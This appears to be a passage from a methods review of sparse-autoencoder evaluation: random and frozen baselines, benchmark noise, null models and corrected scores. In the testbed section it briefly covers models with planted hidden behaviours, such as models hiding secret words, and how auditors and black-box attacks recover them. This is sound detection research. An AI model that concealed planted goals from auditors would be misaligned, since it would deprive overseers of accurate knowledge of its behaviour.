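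Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen decoder must work by combining nearly random directions. The calculation shows only that the decoder can't match features almost exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 is a noisy version of the feature, and most of its effect on the model may still come from the feature.

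They also tried stricter limits, and the fully frozen decoder supplies the end point.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Reachable cosine with a target at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
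| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All starting directions are drawn evenly from all possibilities.)

Korznikov and colleagues infer from the stable probing and editing scores at limits between 0.80 and 0.95 that these metrics hardly depend on learned directions. The last row suggests that editing does depend on them. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 0.95 closes about three quarters of the gap in RAVEL between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, and 62% of the gap in explained variance, so a small learned component accounts for most of the difference. Probing scores do not show a similar gain.

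The soft-frozen decoder came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, in which small adjustments to random weights account for most of the performance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* supports this for short training runs. It measures how similar SAEs trained from different random seeds are, and compares the result with random dictionaries. When compute was limited, the similarity between trained dictionaries stayed within 1.5% of the random level, even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to when the directions have finished changing.

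### Luck in choosing a latent

The frozen decoder did best in single-latent probing. With 225 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma, it scored 0.70, the same as the trained BatchTopK SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size may inflate such scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance.

Luck with the particular examples can't account for a score of 0.70. Suppose that none of the 73,728 latents has anything to do with the concept, and a researcher picks the one that does best on 1,000 balanced examples. The accuracy of each latent varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

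0.5 / √1,000 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The best of 73,728 uninformative latents will have an accuracy of 57%, about 4.3 standard deviations above average, but it will fall back to 50% on fresh examples. An accuracy of 70% on held-out data therefore means that a latent carries information about the concept.

A random direction can carry such information. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions and two classes of text lay six standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between them would be right 99.9% of the time. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with that line. The classes would be about 0.54 standard deviations apart along that direction, which would give an accuracy of about 61% on both old and new examples. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction can do better if the classes differ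 along the directions of greatest variation. Such partial alignment could produce a score like the frozen encoder's 0.638.

The frozen-decoder baseline can still learn what its latents detect, because training adjusts its encoder. Sparse probing uses only when the latents fire and how strongly, and ignores their decoder directions, so a tie on this test is weak evidence about whether an SAE needs learned directions. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both probing and auto-interpretability. The trained SAE beats it on both, and clearly on auto-interpretability.

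The tie is also limited to part of the data. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.806 and the frozen decoder scored 0.730. On layer 12, using the five best latents widens the gap from 2.9 to 5.2 points. Korznikov and colleagues still consider these margins too small to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

### Editing scores and the idle edit

Half of the RAVEL score rewards changing the intended fact, and the other half rewards leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first half completely and succeeds on the second, so it scores about 0.5 on average. τ-bench has the same problem, since an idle agent passes some of its tasks.

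One failed training run provides a rough check on what these metrics measure. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed on Llama-3-8B, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, which is chance. Its RAVEL score was 0.485, the same as that of another frozen-decoder SAE that had not collapsed.

A score of 0.5 therefore represents no useful editing. On layer 12, at the higher numbers of active latents, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained SAE 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen decoder's scores as surprisingly good, but an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. In the three-seed averages, the frozen decoder exceeds 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.53. These ties are uninformative because hardly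 any version could edit facts at those layers.

The soft-frozen decoder's tie on layer 12 is more informative, since both versions scored far above 0.5. It shows that RAVEL scores don't distinguish a direction with a large random component from one that training could choose freely, though not that random directions alone are enough.

### A narrower conclusion

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* originally concluded in its abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version says only that the metrics are not enough to certify that features are meaningful. It adds that one of the four architectures did much better than the others on the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues now call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

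The evidence fits the revised claim better. If a metric can't separate good SAEs from bad ones, a tie on it can't show that the SAEs are bad. The same reasoning applies to their suggestion that TopK's success on the planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. They suggest this because frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on Gemma, but they consider the metrics used there insensitive, so TopK may recover real features better without scoring any higher.

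They also compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones on CLIP, a model that processes images and text, by looking at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

For new architectures, they recommend training all three baselines alongside the SAE, with the same data and settings, and comparing them separately on each metric. Several of these metrics come from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin audits its reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

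### Supervised methods that beat SAEs

SAEs have also lost to simple methods that learn from labelled examples, but these losses don't test the benchmark in the same way. A frozen SAE lacks something that a trained SAE is supposed to have learned, so a tie between them casts doubt on the metric. A supervised probe has labels as well as the same activations, so if it wins, the benchmark may be sound and the SAE less useful for the task.

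In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or a basketball player's name. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions trained on up to 128 latents, chosen because their average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

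They wanted to know whether SAEs would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this first with only the baselines to choose from, then with SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. Because the test data are separate, a method that did well on the validation data by luck doesn't inflate the result.

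With plenty of training data from Gemma-2-9B, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there were few training examples or the classes were very unequal. Validation scores are misleading when training data is mislabelled or test data comes from a different distribution, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. Logistic regression was better on average in both.

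They had expected SAEs to help in these difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. Part of the failure under changed conditions came from latents irrelevant to the task. Removing latents that another language model judged less relevant improved the SAE probe on recognising the phrase "living room" after a change of language, and on one logical entailment task. SAEs also helped reveal spurious patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but improved baselines without SAEs found the same problems.

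AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text includes a given concept. In the SAE version, researchers set the latent for that concept to a fixed value α. If the latent's current value is z and its direction is d, the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − z) d.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) note that simple baselines beat SAEs on AxBench, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than other approaches. They object that prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train language models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the question is whether SAE directions represent concepts, but it is weaker if the question is how to steer a model.

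Their own experiments suggest that AxBench underestimated SAEs by using the wrong latents. They matched latents to concepts with a labelled dataset rather than with descriptions written by a language model, choosing latents that fired often on texts about the concept and rarely on others. With these latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights, but still performed worse than prompting. The dictionary therefore contained useful directions that the original labels did not identify, but finding them took the kind of labelled data that SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary.

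Steering would also be a good test of the frozen decoder. It changes the activation only along d, so a latent that fires on the right texts but has a random direction should fail to produce the concept, even if it does well in sparse probing.

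## 2025 and 2026: checking the scores and reporting them against baselines

Korznikov and colleagues found that several common SAE metrics barely separate trained dictionaries from partly random ones. Chanin tested SAE metrics by checking whether an SAE gets the same score twice, whether its score rises during training, and whether a higher score means it has recovered the true features better.

His audit covers six metrics from SAEBench. They include RAVEL, auto-interpretability and two versions of sparse probing, one with the usual five datasets and one, called sae-probes, with the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The other two are less familiar:

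- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. Researchers switch off the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one probe for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the N latents that matter most to one probe and measure how much more this damages that probe than the others.

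### Noise between repeated runs

Chanin ran every metric five times, with different random seeds, on one public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, a gap between two SAEs scored once each is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s itself.

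| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

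The trained SAE and the frozen decoder tied at 0.70 in single-latent probing, but each score came from one seed, so by these thresholds a real gap of up to about 0.035 could have gone unnoticed.

RAVEL's score looks more stable than the two halves it averages. Between runs, the half that rewards changing the intended fact varied by 0.019 and the half that rewards leaving other facts alone varied by 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001, so the two halves must have moved in opposite directions.

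### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Scores for auto-interpretability, RAVEL and both kinds of probing rose during training, while those for TPP and SCR at N = 500 fell. TPP fell by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens in all four SAEs. SCR also fell at the standard setting of N = 10 in two of the four. Taken at face value, the falling scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

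A likely reason is that a better SAE concentrates an attribute in fewer latents, so most of the 500 latents switched off are unrelated to it. The TPP results fit this explanation, since TPP rose in all four SAEs for N up to 10 and fell in all four at N = 50 and above. The SCR results fit less well, because SCR declined in three of the SAEs even at N = 2.

Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. To imitate that, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between versions, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. For nine scores, a different version did best with each seed. If the best version were picked at random each time, all three picks would differ 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. One would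 therefore expect a result like this from scores that mostly reflect noise, though Chanin rightly does not treat it as separate evidence of noise.

### A perfect SAE that loses to trained ones

To check the metrics against known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features. He built equivalents of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks from the planted features, but could not do so for auto-interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model. He then computed the rank correlation between each metric and two measures of true quality: the average cosine between latent directions and their matched features, and the F1 of each latent as a detector of its feature.

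| Metric | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it saturates. On single features, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while the average cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A developer could improve an SAE considerably without changing its sparse probing accuracy.

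As a negative control, Chanin repeated the tasks with rare features that an SAE of this size was not expected to represent. A good metric should not correlate with SAE quality on these features. Probing mostly passed this test, with correlations of 0.19 and −0.22. TPP at N = 10 correlated more strongly with quality on these features (0.42) than on those the SAEs should have learned.

He also built an oracle whose directions are the 4,096 most common true features and whose latents fire exactly when those features are active. The oracle scored lower on SCR, at the metric's standard setting, than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Corrected SCR scores therefore have no usable ceiling, since 11 imperfect SAEs would score above 1 if the oracle were the ceiling.

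SCR's correlation with direction match also depended on the data, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features fired. With only five trained SAEs per variant, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, but a change that small is not enough to explain the whole range.

### Randomised controls on a real SAE

Chanin damaged a second public SAE for Gemma in two ways. In the first control, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that every latent still fired at the right time but added the wrong direction. In the second, he replaced the weights with random ones and set the firing threshold so that about 125 latents, the usual number, stayed active.

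| Metric | Public SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights | Corrected against random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.45 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.53 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.31 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.57 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | – |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | – |

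(Averages over three seeds with fewer datasets than usual. The corrected scores use a ceiling of 1.)

Shuffling the decoder left the probing and auto-interpretability scores unchanged, which confirms that neither can support a claim about an SAE's directions. The RAVEL and SCR scores dropped sharply. Chanin counts TPP as having dropped too, but its score for the intact SAE varied by 0.029 between seeds. By his formula, averages over three seeds would have to differ by about 0.066 to distinguish a drop from that variation, but they differ by 0.042.

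The random SAE scores 0.744 in probing, where guessing would score 0.5, so its random weights clearly pass on information from Gemma's activations. Chanin describes the 0.744 as a no-information floor, but it measures what random detectors can extract from a trained model, which makes it a more demanding baseline than chance.

The random SAE is too weak a baseline for RAVEL. It scores 0.291, while an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The random SAE presumably scores lower because it also disturbs the facts that should stay the same. Using 0.5 as the baseline instead of 0.291 lowers the public SAE's corrected score from 0.57 to 0.39.

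### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, like a poll result. Researchers first specify the questions the explanation has to answer, the explanations they will consider, and the measure of error D. An explanation e then has the expected error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e).

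Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme. The questions are swaps between two runs, and the candidates are alignments between the network and an algorithm. D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so the accuracy is 1 − L. Researchers test only a sample of swaps, so the accuracy has a margin of error, which they often don't report.

The paper distinguishes four problems: an estimate can be noisy, no candidate may fit the network, several incompatible candidates may fit it equally well, or the measured quantity may not be what the claim is about. The last problem arises, for example, when a researcher treats a probe's success at predicting a property as evidence that the network computes it. Null models help mainly with this problem, and the right null model depends on the claim.

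| Null model | What it preserves | What a lead over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture and input text | Training produced something, possibly only better word vectors |
| Layers redrawn, word vectors kept | Trained word vectors | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block redrawn | The rest of the network | This block matters |
| Activations rotated at random | All lengths and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons or on how later layers read the activations |
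| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | Later training added something |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The method did more than fit arbitrary labels |

The choice of null matters because a probe can tie with some nulls whether or not the network learned the property. Rotation is one such null for an ordinary linear probe. For any rotation R, w · x = (Rw) · (Rx), so the probe can make the same predictions from rotated activations as from the originals.

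The paper applies the first two nulls to probes, with 100 randomised networks in each experiment. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the null. In the third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after passing through randomised layers they still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, so their lead was not due to chance. But the lead was modest, because most of what the probe could read was already in the place names.

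### Why beating a null is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out such artefacts "a low bar", and a small example in its appendix shows why. Two units, A and B, both copy a yes/no input X, and the network outputs yes if either unit says yes. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as do a circuit with only B and one with both. Most random networks would fail this test, so all three circuits could beat the null, but they describe different mechanisms. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Intervening on the units does. If a researcher forces either unit to yes when X is no, the network answers yes, and only the circuit with both units predicts this in both cases. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate circuits.

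The paper also answers several alternative views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but many improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Those who believe that a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out. Others would describe networks with ordinary statistics and leave causes aside, but this doesn't work for claims such as "this component performs this step". Still others prefer simpler explanations, but the example with A and B shows that two explanations can be equally simple.

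The paper argues that even engineers, who judge an explanation by its usefulness, can get dead salmons from a benchmark of usefulness. This argument is less convincing when the benchmark measures the final goal directly. If a steering method makes a model behave as intended, it works even if a random direction would have done the same. The random baseline then shows only that the method was unnecessary. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

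### How many null runs are enough

The p-value given earlier for random circuits works for any null model. If r of n null runs score at least as high as the trained network, it is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + n).

If a trained network is no different from the n null runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). That is 0.053 for 18 null runs and 0.05 for 19, so the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least 19.

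Testing many layers raises the number of null runs needed, for the same reason that the salmon's voxels needed a correction. With 12 layers and the simplest correction, each layer needs a p-value of 0.05 / 12 or lower, which takes at least 239 null runs. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null network takes fewer runs. Choosing the best of 12 layers then gives the trained and null networks the same opportunity for a high score by chance, so 19 runs are enough again.

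Researchers can generate null scores quickly when they only have to redraw weights and refit a probe. But each SAE in the frozen-baseline experiments took about 12 hours on one processor, so 19 frozen SAEs would take more than nine days. Training three SAEs of each kind would take less time. There are 20 ways to split the six scores into a trained group and a frozen group of three each. If all runs are independent and every trained SAE beats every frozen one, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

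### Baselines for each kind of testbed

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines and a public platform for checking interpretability studies in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later showed that both were partly right. One of their guidelines is to run a method on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights and check that its results get worse. They keep such guidelines general and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

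Rules can be more specific for a testbed, because its makers know how they planted the answer and which cues they may have left. The following table proposes such rules, based on cases in the earlier sections. They are not an established standard.

| Testbed | Null network | Random dictionary | Input-only predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-feature data | None exists; use noise with the same covariance | Same number of random directions, and a frozen decoder | Not applicable, since the activations are the input | True directions with true firing; also a supervised probe |
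| Compiled transformers | Non-zero weights redrawn, zeros kept | Only for methods that learn directions | Rules based on component type, position or weight size | The compiled circuit |
| Board-game models | Random layers with trained move vectors | Frozen-decoder SAE of the same size | Linear classifier on the recent moves | Program that computes the board from the moves |
| Models with planted behaviours | The model before planting, or one with a different secret | Frozen-decoder SAE on the same model | Outside language model with the prompt and the list of possible secrets | Auditor who knows the secret |

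Benchmarks with planted features need two ceilings. The first is the score of an oracle given the true answers, which tests the metric, and SCR failed that test. The second is the score of a supervised probe, which is more realistic because it may be impossible for any encoder to recover the true answers from overlapping features. On SynthSAEBench, the probe still scored clearly higher than the best SAE architecture.

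In a compiled transformer, the pattern of zero weights may reveal the circuit. Randomly redrawing the nonzero weights destroys the program but keeps that pattern, so a discovery method that still ranks the compiled edges first must be responding to the layout of the weights. Here a structure-only predictor replaces the input-only one, because the answer is part of the network, not a property of the prompt. The compiled circuit should score perfectly on faithfulness. If it doesn't, the problem is how the test corrupts the other edges.

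The moves of a chess game determine the board, so an input-only predictor with enough capacity would be the oracle. The predictor therefore has to be weak, for instance a linear classifier that sees only the last few moves. It would recognise a knight that has just moved to f3 but not one that arrived 20 moves earlier. A method that beats this predictor has recovered something about the game's state beyond the latest moves. Coverage has no chance level of its own, so the null network provides one.

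For a planted behaviour, the model from before the planting is a better null than an untrained network, which can't write a sentence. The earlier model differs from the final one in little besides the planted behaviour. A comparison of this kind exposed the verbalisers that answered from their own knowledge. When 20 models hide 20 different words, researchers can also shuffle the answer key among the models and rescore the same guesses, which gives thousands of null results without running a model again. The report should also include the best black-box attack's result, because auditors could use that attack instead. Testing an auditor who already knows the secret shows whether correct answers are graded as correct.

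### Corrected scores for the frozen baselines

The main results of Korznikov and colleagues look different as baseline-corrected scores. With the frozen decoder as the baseline and a ceiling of 1:

- explained variance: (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64;
- RAVEL, using the middle of the reported ranges: (0.73 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.33;
- single-latent probing: (0.70 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.

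These three figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for a JumpReLU SAE with 160 active latents, the second for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 or more, and the third for a BatchTopK SAE with 225. The three-seed averages allow the same calculation for one SAE type at one sparsity.

| Baseline | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
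| Frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

(BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents.)

Based on the spread between seeds, the standard error is about 0.06 for the 0.09 and about 0.07 for the 0.37. The trained SAE's lead in single-latent probing could therefore be noise, but its lead over random directions in editing is probably real. The relevant baseline depends on the claim, so an average over the table would not be meaningful. For probing, the baseline is the frozen encoder, which gives a score of 0.23. For the claim that the learned directions allow better edits, it is the frozen decoder, which gives a score of 0.37.

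The ceiling of 1 is also an assumption. If no method could score above 0.9 on RAVEL, the corrected score of 0.37 would become 0.48. A useful report therefore gives the raw score, the baseline's score, the ceiling, the number of runs and the spread of their scores alongside each corrected score. It also uses a baseline that was named before the results were in.

The frozen-baseline protocol of Korznikov and colleagues is a sensible minimum for SAEs on ordinary language models, where the true features are unknown. However, it covers only the random-dictionary column of the testbed table and requires several seeds only "where feasible". Chanin's shuffled decoder would be an easy addition, because it needs no training and shows which metrics don't depend on the decoder directions.
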